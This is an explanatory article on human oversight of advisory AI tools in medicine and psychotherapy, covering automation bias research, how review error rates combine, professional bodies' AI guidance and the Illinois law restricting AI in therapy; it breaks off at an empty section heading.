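# Human oversight and informed use of advisory AI tools in clinical and counselling practice

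## What it means for an AI tool to be advisory

An advisory tool is an artificial intelligence (AI) tool whose output a qualified person should judge before anyone acts on it. Doctors, psychologists and counsellors use such tools to suggest diagnoses, draft messages to patients and write up sessions. A suggested diagnosis has no effect until a clinician accepts it, and a drafted message is not sent until somebody approves it. Prescribing software has long worked this way, showing doctors warnings that they can dismiss. Large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from text and can answer questions and draft prose, have extended this arrangement to much more of the working day.

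Diagnostic tools take in symptoms, test results or images and return a likely condition or a next step. They are a type of decision support software, which gives clinicians recommendations about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition. Other tools draft replies to patients' written questions. AI note-taking tools record or transcribe a consultation and draft the clinical note. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 28% of physicians used AI for billing codes, charts or visit notes, 19% for draft replies to patients (up from 9% in 2024) and 17% for help with diagnosis. Psychologists use AI for similar work. Of the 294 AI users in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Psychological Practice* (2025), 31.6% used it to write session notes and 21.1% to generate recommendations.

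Chatbots that clients use between appointments fit the definition poorly, because no qualified person sees the answer before the client does. They are still common. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* reports a survey of more than 1,200 US psychologists, 35% of whom had patients using AI as an extra therapist. Often such a chatbot is advisory only because its output carries a short disclaimer, such as a statement that it does not replace professional advice.

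### Who each safeguard addresses

Laws and professional guidance set out four safeguards for these tools. People often discuss them together, but they apply to different people and serve different purposes.

| Safeguard | What it is | Addressee | What it should achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | Arrangements by which a person can check, change, reject or stop what an AI tool produces | The clinician, and the organisation that sets the clinician's working conditions | Wrong output does no harm |
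| Instructions for use | The maker's written statement of a tool's purpose, intended users, limits, performance and required checks | The clinician | The clinician knows when to rely on the tool and what to check |
| Disclosure | Telling a patient or client that AI is in use and for what | The patient | The patient knows |
| Consent | A patient's informed and revocable agreement | The patient, who answers | The patient has decided, and can change the decision |

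Instructions for use are meant to support informed use, which means that the user has been told and understands what the tool is for, how it fails and what to check. *Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI*, a study from a European clinical network, proposes a standard document for this, modelled on the leaflet that comes with medicine.

Of oversight, instructions, disclosure and consent, only oversight acts directly on a wrong output. Instructions work through the person overseeing the tool. Disclosure and consent protect the patient's say in their care, but patients can rarely check a diagnosis. In the survey experiment *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, 84.2% of participants rated a patient-facing AI label easy to understand. This self-reported rating doesn't show that they would know when the labelled device goes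 wrong.

### Why the output stays advisory

A tool works only from the data it receives. A patient's record may omit a medicine that another hospital prescribed, and a transcript leaves out the client's facial expressions. Van Zyl (2026), in *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*, adds that clients' symptoms rarely fit neat diagnostic categories. Tools also make errors when the data is complete. The reviews of note-taking tools that van Zyl cites describe omitted content, misattributions and invented details, and no system they covered was consistently free of error.

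Advice can also mislead by sounding more certain than the evidence allows. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, Okumura (2026) gave four leading LLMs statistics too weak to show cause and effect. The models pointed out the weakness in 91.7% to 100% of trials when prompted for academic scrutiny, but in 6.7% to 18.3% when prompted for practical recommendations. The scenarios came from business, so the rates for clinical questions may differ, but a clinician who asks what to do next is also asking for a practical recommendation.

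Accountability is a separate reason for AI tools to remain advisory, since software, unlike a licensed person, cannot answer to a court or a licensing board. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) places both authority and accountability with the clinician, but acknowledges that the law has not settled how to divide responsibility when AI-assisted diagnosis harms someone. A final reason is that patients have a say in their care. The right treatment depends partly on what the patient is willing to put up with, so someone has to ask them.

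Some of these reasons will weaken as AI tools improve. Better tools with fuller access to records will have fewer gaps and make fewer mistakes, and van Zyl already cites accuracies of 83% to nearly 100% for machine-learning diagnosis of psychological conditions, higher than humans achieve. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) note the irony that developers build a system to outperform human experts, and organisations then make those experts responsible for catching its mistakes. Accountability and the patient's say do not depend on accuracy, so they remain reasons for a clinician to sign the output, but a signature is not evidence that anyone has found the errors in it.

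### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount information that contradicts it. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes an older definition by Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias can lead a psychologist to make a commission error by acting on wrong advice, such as copying the software's mistaken diagnosis into a report, or an omission error by missing a problem, such as a suicide risk, because the software did not flag it.

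In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) asked 120 Australian medical students in their final two years to prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each case contained one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. In some cases the software flagged the dangerous medicine, in some it gave no alerts, and in others it missed the danger and raised a false alarm about a safe medicine. The students knew that alerts were occasionally wrong and were told to always double-check against a drug reference built into the system.

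The students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of cases without alerts and 8.3% with correct alerts. With wrong alerts they missed it in 77.8%, and in 64.3% of those cases they also withheld the safe medicine. Wrong alerts therefore left patients worse off than no alerts, even though the students had been explicitly told to check. The participants were students and the alerts were simple, so the exact rates probably don't apply to experienced doctors using LLMs.

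The 49.1% is a reminder that not every missed error is automation bias, since people also miss things unaided. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-assisted pathology, describes a stricter measure that counts cases in which a person first judged correctly and then switched to the software's wrong answer.

Researchers disagree about what makes the bias worse. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* lists time pressure, demanding tasks and systems that seem authoritative. *Stuck on Suggestions* finds the earlier evidence on time pressure inconclusive, and in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues neither interruptions nor more complex cases made a significant difference. There is firmer evidence that effort and attitude matter. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled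 data with AI help. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when correcting them took extra work, or when they thought well of AI.

### The chain a safeguard depends on

An instruction like "check before use" prevents harm only if the person using the tool receives it, reads and understands it, has enough time and knowledge to find any error, and is free to act on what they find. Drawing on philosophy and psychology, Sterz and colleagues similarly conclude that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (including their attention), and the intention to reduce risk.

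In a hypothetical case, a woman writes to her family doctor with symptoms of a urinary infection. An AI tool reads her record and drafts a reply offering trimethoprim, a common antibiotic. She takes methotrexate for arthritis, but a hospital prescribes it and it isn't on the practice's medication list. Together the two drugs can damage the bone marrow, sometimes fatally. The tool's maker instructs users to check for medicines from other prescribers before sending a reply.

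The doctor may never have seen those instructions, because they went to the practice manager. The instructions may also be too vague to help. *How AI should be used in radiology* found that a significant number of commercial radiology products had incomplete or ambiguous statements of intended use.

Clinicians and AI experts interviewed for *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems* warned that users may ignore or misread even essential information unless it is clear and easy to reach, preferably inside the software itself. In the American Medical Association's survey, 27% of physicians had received no training on AI, and only 11% of the rest reported receiving a lot. Device approval does not solve these problems because, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, it evaluates technical performance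 but not whether users can safely interpret the output.

The hardest part of this case is having the time and knowledge to find the error. A doctor could reread the draft ten times without finding it, because nothing in the text looks wrong. To find it, the doctor has to open a scanned hospital letter or phone the patient while forty other drafts wait, and has to know why methotrexate matters. Such knowledge can fade. Van Zyl describes a study of doctors who perform colonoscopies. After they had worked with AI detection for a period, the rate at which they found precancerous growths without it fell from 28% to 22%.

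The doctor must also be free to discard the draft. A manager who tracks reply times can discourage this, and so can the fear of a lawsuit. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged hypothetical malpractice cases. They held a radiologist more culpable for missing an abnormality when AI had found it. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were less likely to find a radiologist liable if the radiologist had agreed with the AI than if the radiologist had disagreed. Telling the jurors the AI's error rate also made them more lenient. These were hypothetical cases, but a clinician who expects real juries to reason this way has a reason to agree with the software.

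If each of the four conditions held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold together only about 66% of the time. In this example, disclosing that software had drafted the reply from the patient's practice record might protect her by prompting her to mention the methotrexate, but that would be luck, and designers should not rely on it.

### How many errors get through

If a share *e* of outputs are wrong and the reviewer misses a share *m* of those errors, then the share of all outputs that are wrong and get through is *e* × *m*. For example, if 5% of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the reviewer misses half of them, review reduces the number of wrong outputs that get through from 50 to 25.

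Suppose a better version of the tool halves the error rate, from 50 wrong outputs in 1,000 to 25. If the reviewer still misses half of them, the number that get through also halves, from 25 to 12 or 13. If the reviewer becomes less careful and misses 80%, 20 get through, and most of the improvement is lost. If the reviewer approves everything, all 25 get through, as many as before. A reviewer who was more careful at the start can end up letting through more errors than with the old tool. Someone who missed only 30% let 15 through, and if that person drifts to missing 80% with the better tool, the number rises to 20. In general, halving the error rate lets more errors through whenever the reviewer's miss rate more than doubles.

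There are decent reasons to expect *m* to rise as *e* falls. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises the long-standing finding that people monitoring for a signal detect it less well as it becomes rarer and the watch grows longer. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervising AI agents fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects in the task right after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, but when 2.5% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer sees about 39 correct ones for every error.

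In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested the idea on 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 résumés. Recruiters with the higher-quality AI judged the applications less accurately than those with the lower-quality AI, who put in more effort and spent longer on each résumé. The study was of hiring, not medicine, but its result matches the pattern in which a rise in *m* outweighs a fall in *e*.

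Incentives have a similar effect. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, build a model on the same product, the chance of an AI error times the chance that the human misses it. Extra care helps only when the AI is wrong, so the reward for care shrinks with the error rate. If an employer pays in simple proportion to accurate results, the minimum payment that sustains a given level of effort doubles each time the error rate halves. More elaborate accuracy-based schemes slow this growth, but the payment still rises without limit as errors approach zero. Yin and colleagues propose planting known errors among the tasks and paying a bonus for each one the worker corrects, so that effort depends on how many errors the employer plants. Few clinicians earn a fee per accurate review, and a clinic would have to make sure that no planted error reached a patient. The underlying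 problem still applies in clinics, because a tired doctor who has already checked many correct drafts gains little from checking another.

Review can also introduce errors, because reviewers sometimes overrule correct advice. Sterz and colleagues attribute this to too little trust in the system or to overconfidence. The students in the study by Lyell and colleagues overrode correct alerts in 8.3% of cases. If *r* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrules, the total error after review is *e* × *m* + (1 − *e*) × *r*. In the starting example, the reviewer removes 25 errors and handles 950 correct outputs, so review reduces total errors only if *r* stays below about 2.6%. With the better tool and *m* at 80%, the reviewer removes 5 errors and handles 975 correct outputs, and the limit drops to about 0.5%. These limits hold only if every error is equally harmful, which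 is rarely true. Rewording a correct message does a patient no harm, while withholding the right drug can do as much harm as prescribing the wrong one.

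## What professional bodies tell psychologists, counsellors and doctors

Most of what professional bodies tell their members about AI applies duties from codes of ethics that predate LLMs. The main example for psychologists is *Ethical guidance for AI in the professional practice of health service psychology* (2025), in which the American Psychological Association gives practical considerations and recommendations for those who work in health care. The association's Mental Health Technology Advisory Committee developed it in line with principles that psychologists already accepted, including beneficence (doing good), integrity, justice and respect for human dignity.

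Videra Health's *Navigating the APA's AI Ethical Guidance* (2025), a software vendor's summary, lists six duties: be transparent with clients, guard against bias, protect client data, validate the tools, maintain human oversight and understand the legal responsibilities. Each extends a duty psychologists already had. The connections are clearest in the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2024), a draft revision of its ethics code that keeps standards from the existing code and adds a section on technology.

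### Six duties and where they come from

Under the draft code, transparency comes from informed consent, which includes telling clients who will have access to their information, what privacy risks electronic transmission brings and where confidentiality ends. The list doesn't mention AI, but an AI note-taking tool can affect all three. Consent is also continuous, so a psychologist who adopts such a tool partway through a course of therapy has to give existing clients updated information. The draft requires consent before any audio or video recording, which applies to a tool that records sessions but not to one that suggests a diagnosis from typed notes. The standard that applies most directly to the diagnostic tool is a general one, that psychologists communicate a technology's limitations, risks and benefits to the relevant parties. This is closer to disclosure than to consent.

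The duty to guard against bias comes from the principle of justice, under which psychologists take precautions so that their own biases do not lead to unjust practices. With AI, the duty extends to biases in the tool, which the psychologist may not share. Cooper, Ardalan and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Psychotherapy*, a report for the association's psychotherapy division, call checking output for discriminatory assumptions a professional obligation. This is hard to do one client at a time, because if a tool slightly underestimates depression in one ethnic group, each output can look reasonable and the pattern appears only across many cases.

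Data protection follows from confidentiality. Before adopting a technology that collects personal data, psychologists must have a reasonable understanding of who owns the data and who handles it. In the US, a vendor that handles protected health information must sign a privacy contract. Cooper and colleagues warn that many general-purpose platforms explicitly disclaim compliance with health privacy law. Removing names is often not enough, because the details needed to analyse a case can also identify the client.

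Validating a tool combines two older duties, to stay within one's competence and to work from evidence. The draft code asks psychologists who use AI to make reasonable efforts to review the validity evidence for the intended use. For example, a study of a depression questionnaire in adults would not be enough to support using it with teenagers. A psychologist could do this review well and still sign an inaccurate note, because a tool that is usually right can be wrong about a particular client.

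Overseeing an AI tool resembles supervising an assistant. Psychologists may delegate only work that the other person can do competently, and they must monitor and review the result. That standard covers delegation to people, but under the draft's technology section, psychologists likewise do not permit technology to override their professional judgement. Cooper and colleagues advise psychologists to reason independently, whenever feasible, before consulting a model, then to verify its output, and to review AI-assisted documents before adding them to the record. Forming a view first gives the psychologist something to compare the output with.

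Legal responsibility rests on the idea that professionals answer for their own work. When psychologists use AI, the draft makes them responsible for the content, including findings and recommendations. The draft requires only reasonable efforts for validity evidence, but its standard on content has no such qualifier and no exception for errors the psychologist could not have found.

### What anyone can enforce

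The 2025 guidance is advice. In the draft code's account of the association's rules, only the numbered standards are enforceable. The association's ethics committee can open a case against a member who breaches one, and a state licensing board that has adopted the code can impose its own sanctions, including on non-members. The code's principles are ideals, and the association's formal guidelines are not enforceable either. The AI guidance doesn't have even that formal status, since Cooper and colleagues note that the association has no formal guidelines on AI use, only a brief advisory and the guidance document. Their own report is neither association policy nor a practice guideline. (Illinois has since written limits on AI in therapy into law.)

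The revised code, which would make several of these duties enforceable, is not yet in force. The public comment period closed in March 2025. The Society of Addiction Psychology (2025) reported that the task force had received more than 2,650 comments, that 66 groups had commented, and that another draft would follow. In August 2026 the American Psychological Association's convention programme, *Ethics Committee Presents*, still referred to a "current draft". A month later Cooper and colleagues cited the code last amended in 2017, which they describe as older than the technology it now has to govern.

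Advice can still acquire some force indirectly, because the draft defines "reasonable" as the prevailing professional judgement of psychologists doing similar work in similar circumstances. If most psychologists come to accept the 2025 guidance, a colleague who ignores it will struggle to call their efforts reasonable. But under the same definition, light checks will probably satisfy the standard if they become the norm in the profession.

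The American Counseling Association is also revising its code of ethics, which dates from 2014. According to *Understanding the Upcoming Changes to the ACA Code of Ethics* (2026), from the US certification board for counsellors (NBCC), the new code will be shorter, and AI will be covered in separate guidelines that the association can change quickly. The psychologists' draft instead puts AI into the standards themselves, which take years to change but which an ethics committee can enforce. According to a notice on the association's *ACA Code of Ethics* (2026) page, the final version was due in autumn 2026.

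### Differences over consent and responsibility

The Australian Psychological Society asks for much more specific consent than its American counterpart. Its *Using AI in psychological practice* says psychologists should obtain written consent before using any AI tool that involves client data, influences clinical decisions or contributes to records. A general statement that the practice uses AI is not enough. Each tool needs its own consent because a note-taking tool, a therapeutic assistant and a digital mood diary carry different risks. The psychologist should explain what information the tool will use and in what form, who can access it, how the practice stores it, what the privacy risks are, and that the client can withdraw.

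The society also says psychologists should use AI only if it improves outcomes for clients or at least does not worsen them. Efficiency alone is not a sufficient justification, and many time-saving tools might fail this test. For example, a note-taking tool that saves an hour a day is acceptable only if the notes and the therapy are no worse.

The American Counseling Association's *Recommendations for Practicing Counselors and Their Use of AI* likewise calls for explicit informed consent, and for counsellors to explain each tool's purpose and potential benefits. Several recommendations cite a numbered standard in the 2014 *ACA Code of Ethics*. The advice to learn how AI works, for instance, is based on the standard that counsellors practise within the boundaries of their competence. The code's requirement to use clear and understandable language when discussing consent also applies to consent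 for AI tools, so giving clients a vendor's privacy policy to sign is unlikely to be enough. Under the recommendations, counsellors should not use AI as the sole tool for diagnosis or assessment, and should weigh its suggestions against the client's history and cultural context.

For doctors, the American Medical Association has focused on the quality of AI tools and on training the people who use them. In June 2026 its delegates adopted policies stating that AI should be an assistive tool and that physicians should get information they can understand and evaluate (*AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*). Henry (2026) reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that, depending on the tool, this information may include its data sources and a grading of the medical evidence. The association also "highly" recommends that doctors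 receive training before using AI in the medical record, covering the harms that an AI-generated document can cause.

The bodies also disagree about who answers for a bad outcome. The Australian society holds psychologists solely responsible. In *Top 10 Principles for Understanding Artificial Intelligence in Psychology*, written for the Global Psychology Alliance, Clinton, Elgier and colleagues say that psychologists share accountability with other stakeholders, such as developers and institutions, and should press for governance that distributes it appropriately. Under their principles, psychologists remain accountable for AI-informed decisions at any level of automation, but a vendor or employer can also be at fault.

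| Text | Force | Main demand concerning AI |
|---|---|---|
| American Psychological Association, 2017 ethics code | Enforceable against members, and against others where a licensing board has adopted it | General duties such as consent and confidentiality |
| American Psychological Association, 2025 guidance | Advice | The six duties |
| American Psychological Association, draft code | None until adoption | Psychologists answer for all AI content in their work |
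| Australian Psychological Society, guidelines | Guidelines for members; the national regulator has its own code | Written consent for each tool |
| American Counseling Association, AI recommendations | Advice, partly resting on a code that members must follow | Explicit consent; AI never the sole tool for diagnosis |
| American Medical Association, 2026 policies | Positions for the association's advocacy and education work | Physician oversight; visible evidence behind the advice |
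| Global Psychology Alliance, principles | Advice that supports local laws and codes | Clients opt in to use of their data; shared accountability |

The International Association of Applied Psychology's *Global Developments in Ethics Relevant to Psychology* reports that the Psychology Board of Australia has regulated all psychologists under its own code of conduct since 1 December 2025. The Australian Psychological Society's code of ethics governs only the society's members, and only members can access its detailed AI guidelines.

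### Why the bodies say that AI assists

These bodies all agree that AI should support professional judgement, not replace it, but they give different reasons, and the evidence for those reasons also differs.

The best-supported reason for human oversight is accountability. In *AI in Psychological Practice*, from the association of psychology licensing boards in the US and Canada (ASPPB), the psychologist Ernest Wayde observes that AI has no responsibility and no licence. This needs no experiment to support it because it describes how licensing works now, but legislators could change the licensing rules. Utah is piloting autonomous prescribing by AI, and the American Medical Association's delegates have asked the association to study how regulators might license AI that performs clinical functions.

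Other reasons concern what AI currently does badly. After the release of ChatGPT, the American Psychiatric Association warned its members, in *APA Urges Caution About Incorporating AI Into Clinical Practice*, that using AI for clinical decisions was still very risky and had little or no evidence base. In March 2026, a spokesperson for the counsellors described the technology as "still in its infancy". Both positions could change once the tools improve. The American Medical Association's science council, which Henry quotes, is more careful. It lists opaque reasoning and invented content among the problems and considers the long-term effect on patient outcomes undetermined. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that a doctor with AI does better than AI alone.

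Cooper and colleagues argue that better tools would not change the answer. They think psychotherapy depends on inherently human capacities, and that a model has nothing at stake in what happens to the patient. They support part of this with decades of research showing that the quality of the relationship between therapist and client is among the strongest predictors of outcome. That research concerns human therapy and doesn't test whether software could form a useful relationship, or help some people without one. They also say, without citing a comparison, that AI tools manage clinical safety less well than therapists do. Their case is stronger when they list things a therapist does in a crisis, such as contacting the local emergency department and completing the forms that the state requires.

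The American Counseling Association makes a similar claim about empathy in *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026). Its evidence is a survey of more than 770 counsellors, nearly 71% of whom believed that AI would decrease overall mental health. These are the opinions of people whose work AI might replace, and some questions were about products that clients use alone. John Whyte, the American Medical Association's chief executive, says that patients deserve a physician who understands their individual needs, which is a statement of values presented without data.

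The American Psychiatric Association's *The Basics of Augmented Intelligence* follows the doctors' association in reading "AI" as "augmented intelligence", a term that emphasises the assistive role. Defining AI this way can clarify a policy but cannot justify it, because the definition already assumes that AI's role is to assist.

The Australian society's reason concerns the effect on clinicians. Gemma Sharp, the psychologist who led work on its guidelines, warns that clinicians might rely on the next steps that some note-taking tools now suggest for a client. This could narrow their thinking and give generic advice false authority. She cites no data, but the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which wrong alerts were worse than none, is evidence for her warning. The finding supports keeping the clinician's judgement active, but it also suggests that a rule limiting AI to assisting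 will not be enough to do so.

### How many practitioners use AI, and how many ask

ASPPB reports that 56% of practitioners had used AI within the past year. In an American Psychological Association survey, summarised in epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026), more than three-quarters of psychologists had patients who discussed using AI for mental health.

These figures do not show how many of the 56% had asked their clients first, or how many had read their association's guidance, so we can't tell from them whether the guidance has changed anything. The published results of the counsellors' survey cover only counsellors' views of AI, not their use of it, so they can't answer this either.

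There are a few indirect signs of awareness. The psychologists' draft code drew thousands of comments, but in April 2026 PCA complained in an appeal to counsellors, *Provide your Feedback on the New Ethics Code by 4/24!* (2026), that only 80 people had engaged with the counsellors' draft by the time of the national conference, although the American Counseling Association has more than 62,000 members. This is weak evidence, because both drafts covered much more than AI and few people in any profession read consultation drafts. Awareness may not be enough, since Cooper and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed subtly wrong advice.

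The Australian approach would be easy to audit, because written consent for each tool leaves a document that an employer or regulator can count, unlike a spoken remark at the start of a session. But a signature does not show how well the practice explained the tool. Sharp says that clients are "almost too willing" to agree, and she advises psychologists to slow down and explain where the data goes.

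### Are the professions protecting their territory?

Professional associations represent people who earn their living from work that AI might take over, so a critic can reasonably distrust their conclusion that a professional must always stay in charge. The American Medical Association's 2026 policies give some grounds for this distrust. They call for "preserving physician leadership" and require autonomous tools to work at the direction of the treating physician. They also encourage research that demonstrates how AI can make physician-led teams more effective. A study designed with that aim could not show that some task needs no physician. None of the bodies names a level of accuracy at which it would change its position, even though van Zyl already cites diagnostic accuracies above those of humans.

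Defenders can reply that the professional bodies may be right even if they benefit from the rules, because patients need someone who can lose a licence when care goes wrong. The bodies also allow a great deal of AI use. The counsellors' recommendations state that tools which reduce paperwork "are not automatically unethical", and the 2025 guidance for psychologists is for those who want to bring AI into their practice. The rules also burden members by making them solely responsible for software that somebody else built, which an association that cared only about its members' comfort would be unlikely to do.

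This last reply is weaker than it seems, because responsibility also justifies the licence and the fee. The American Medical Association's campaign against insurers is better evidence of concern for patients. It opposes replacing physician review with AI when health plans decide on coverage, and patients lose care when such a system is wrong. Doctors also lose income, so the motives are still mixed. Overall, the suspicion of self-interest most weakens the untested claims about what AI can never do, and does little to weaken the argument from accountability, which would be just as good if a patients' group made it.

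### Responsibility for a tool that nobody in the clinic can inspect

A psychologist in private practice can see only the training data and test results that a tool's vendor releases. Yet under the draft code, psychologists should make sufficient efforts to ensure that their technologies are analysing data accurately, and under the Australian guidelines they should understand how a tool changes with updates and where its performance may drift. Sterz and colleagues treat knowledge and control as conditions of effective oversight. If a psychologist has neither, the rule assigns blame without reducing errors, and it may even increase them, because a vendor that expects its customers to take the blame has less reason to fix the product. Diaz-Asper, writing about automated language analysis in psychology, argues that gaps in guidance leave individual psychologists to educate themselves about the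 ethical and legal implications, and that this could make the technology riskier.

Personal experience with the tool is a poor substitute for inspection. Suppose one note-taking tool makes a serious error in 1% of notes and another in 2%. A psychologist who reviews 100 notes from the worse tool, and catches every error, still has about a 40% chance of seeing at most one error, which is the average for the better tool. A vendor or a large hospital, with tens of thousands of notes, could easily tell the two apart.

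One answer from professional bodies is that psychologists choose their tools and can refuse those they cannot assess. Clinton and colleagues advise them to use only tools whose makers are open about how they were developed, or otherwise to document the known limitations and seek technical documentation. Cooper and colleagues add that a practice should evaluate a tool before it becomes embedded, since declining it is far easier than removing it. This advice works for psychologists who run a practice but is little help to those whose employer has already bought the software.

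Clinicians can also rely on others to inspect a tool. Doctors prescribe drugs that they could not test themselves, because regulators have reviewed the trials. Under the draft code, psychologists similarly verify that a reputable source, such as an app clearinghouse or a federal policy, recognises the technology as appropriate. This check is only as good as the source's own testing. The American Medical Association has pressed for better information from developers, and its delegates have called for explainable and validated tools (*Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians*, 2025). Its demands on insurers are more specific. When an insurer uses AI to refuse coverage, the association wants the insurer to disclose the clinical logic, evidence sources and version history, and wants an audit at least once a year and after every material change. Clinicians could also benefit from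 this information about the tools they are responsible for.

The most convincing answer distinguishes between inspecting a tool and checking its output. A therapist who was in the session can compare a drafted note with what the client said, without understanding the model that wrote it. It is therefore fair to hold the therapist responsible for the note, provided that the employer allows time for the comparison. The therapist can also disagree with a suicide-risk score, but has no memory of the right answer to compare it with, and would need information about the tool to know whether the score is reliable for similar clients. Sole responsibility is hard to justify in that case. The shared accountability that Clinton and colleagues propose fits better, because the developer holds the data that could show whether the score is reliable.

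## The Illinois law on AI in therapy

In August 2025 Illinois turned several of these professional duties into law for therapists. The *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* (Public Act 104-0054) limits what therapists may do with AI and bars anyone from offering therapy to the public unless a licensed professional conducts it. The Illinois Department of Financial and Professional Regulation (IDFPR), which enforces the Act, reports in *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025) that both chambers of the General Assembly passed it unanimously.

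### Support and therapy

The Act allows AI to help with two kinds of work. Administrative support covers appointments, reminders, billing, insurance claims and messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice. Supplementary support covers other tasks that don't involve interacting with clients, such as keeping client records (including therapy notes), analysing anonymised data to track a client's progress, and finding outside resources or referrals. A licensed professional must review any analysis of client data.

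The law bars AI from taking over therapeutic communication, which means any interaction in a clinical or professional setting intended to diagnose, treat or address someone's mental, emotional or behavioural concerns. This includes talking to clients to understand their feelings, suggesting strategies, working with clients on treatment plans, and offering reassurance or empathy to someone in distress, even in a single sentence.

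Even for permitted uses of AI, the therapist must keep "full responsibility for all interactions, outputs, and data use" associated with the system. This resembles the Australian Psychological Society's position that psychologists alone are responsible, except that the Act also imposes a fine. The Act makes no allowance for a therapist whose employer chose the software.

A licensed professional may not allow AI to:

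1. make independent therapeutic decisions;
2. communicate therapeutically with clients directly, in any form;
3. produce treatment plans or therapeutic recommendations that the professional has not reviewed and approved;
4. detect emotions or mental states.

Only the ban on AI-generated recommendations and treatment plans has an exception for output that the therapist has reviewed. Therapy chatbots and emotion detection remain unlawful even if the therapist reads the transcripts or checks the results, and even if the client consents.

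The department can investigate any suspected violation and, after a hearing, impose a civil penalty on individuals or companies of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act doesn't explain how to count violations. A therapist who recorded 30 clients without consent could face a maximum penalty of $300,000 if each client counts as a violation, or $10,000 if the missing consent form counts as a single violation.

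### Who falls outside the Act

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that are open to the public and don't purport to offer therapy. Peer support means encouragement, without clinical intervention, from people who have lived with mental illness or addiction. Bob Morgan, a state representative quoted in the IDFPR announcement, said that people in Illinois would still have relaxation and calming apps. The Act probably doesn't cover a general-purpose chatbot if its maker doesn't present it as therapy, but this isn't certain because the Act defines therapy to include any service that aims to improve someone's mental health.

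The law's definition of a licensed professional covers psychologists, social workers, counsellors, family therapists and psychiatric nurses, among others, but expressly excludes physicians. The four bans apply to licensed professionals, so they don't bind psychiatrists. If a psychiatrist and a psychiatric nurse in the same clinic both use mood-detecting software, only the nurse breaks the rule. The law also allows only licensed professionals to conduct therapy, so a literal reading would stop psychiatrists from offering psychotherapy at all, which legislators can hardly have intended.

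### Consent to recording

Therapists need consent to use AI for supplementary support when the client's session is recorded or transcribed. They must first tell the client in writing that they will use AI, and for what specific purpose. The client or a legally authorised representative must then agree in writing, on paper or electronically, and can withdraw consent later.

Under the Act, people do not give consent by accepting general terms of use that mention AI among unrelated matters, by hovering over, muting, pausing or closing something on a screen, or by agreeing because they were deceived. The law firm Orrick concludes in *Illinois Enacts Law Regulating AI with Sweeping Implications for Behavioral Health Delivery* (2025) that the consent form probably has to be a separate document.

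The Act requires written consent for supplementary support only when a session is recorded or transcribed, though Orrick's analysis also advises that all supplementary support now needs it. If a therapist types rough notes from memory after a session and asks an LLM to write them up, the Act requires no consent to the AI, even though the client's account of an affair or an assault may reach the software company just as it would from a recording. Other confidentiality law still applies to those notes. The Australian guidelines would require consent here because they cover any AI tool that involves client data. A therapist in Illinois who follows Orrick's broader advice avoids this gap by asking for a few more signatures.

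The Act also doesn't specify what happens to existing recordings when a client withdraws consent, or whether a therapist may turn away a client who refuses to give it.

### One therapist's week

Suppose a licensed clinical social worker in Chicago uses AI for five tasks in one week.

A scheduling assistant that sends reminders and moves appointments is providing administrative support, which needs no consent. Suppose a client replies to a reminder that he is cancelling because he can't see the point of anything any more. If the assistant answers with sympathy, it is offering emotional support in response to distress, which the Act forbids. It should stop and alert the therapist. It is unclear whether it may also send him the number of a crisis line. Finding resources for a client is supplementary support, but a message written to address his distress looks like therapeutic communication.

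If a therapist records a session and a note-taking tool drafts the note, this is supplementary support, and it is lawful if the client has received the written notice and agreed. If the software company later adds a feature that looks for trends across sessions, the therapist would be wise to send a new notice, because the first one had to state the tool's specific purpose.

The tool also offers to draft a treatment plan from the transcript. The therapist may accept on Wednesday, provided she reviews and approves the plan. She must then discuss it with the client herself. Orrick reads the Act as also allowing therapists to endorse and deliver other messages that AI has drafted, which fits the ban on *direct* interaction.

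On Thursday a chatbot checks in with her clients. Asking only whether they want to keep their appointments is scheduling. But if the chatbot asks how their week has been and reflects their answers back to them, it is doing the Act's first example of therapeutic communication. This use is unlawful even if the clients asked for it and the therapist reads every exchange the next morning. A standard depression questionnaire is a harder case. The clients could fill it in on paper, but an AI system that conducts it is probably interacting with them in order to diagnose.

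Software that infers clients' moods from their voices is unlawful under the Act's ban on using AI to detect emotions. A note-taking tool may do something similar, even if nobody bought it for that purpose. The note "Client said he felt hopeless" reports the client's words, but "Client appeared anxious" is an inference about his mental state, of a kind therapists routinely record. The Act doesn't define "detect", so on a strict reading the second note is unlawful if the software wrote it but lawful if the therapist did.

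### What counts as review

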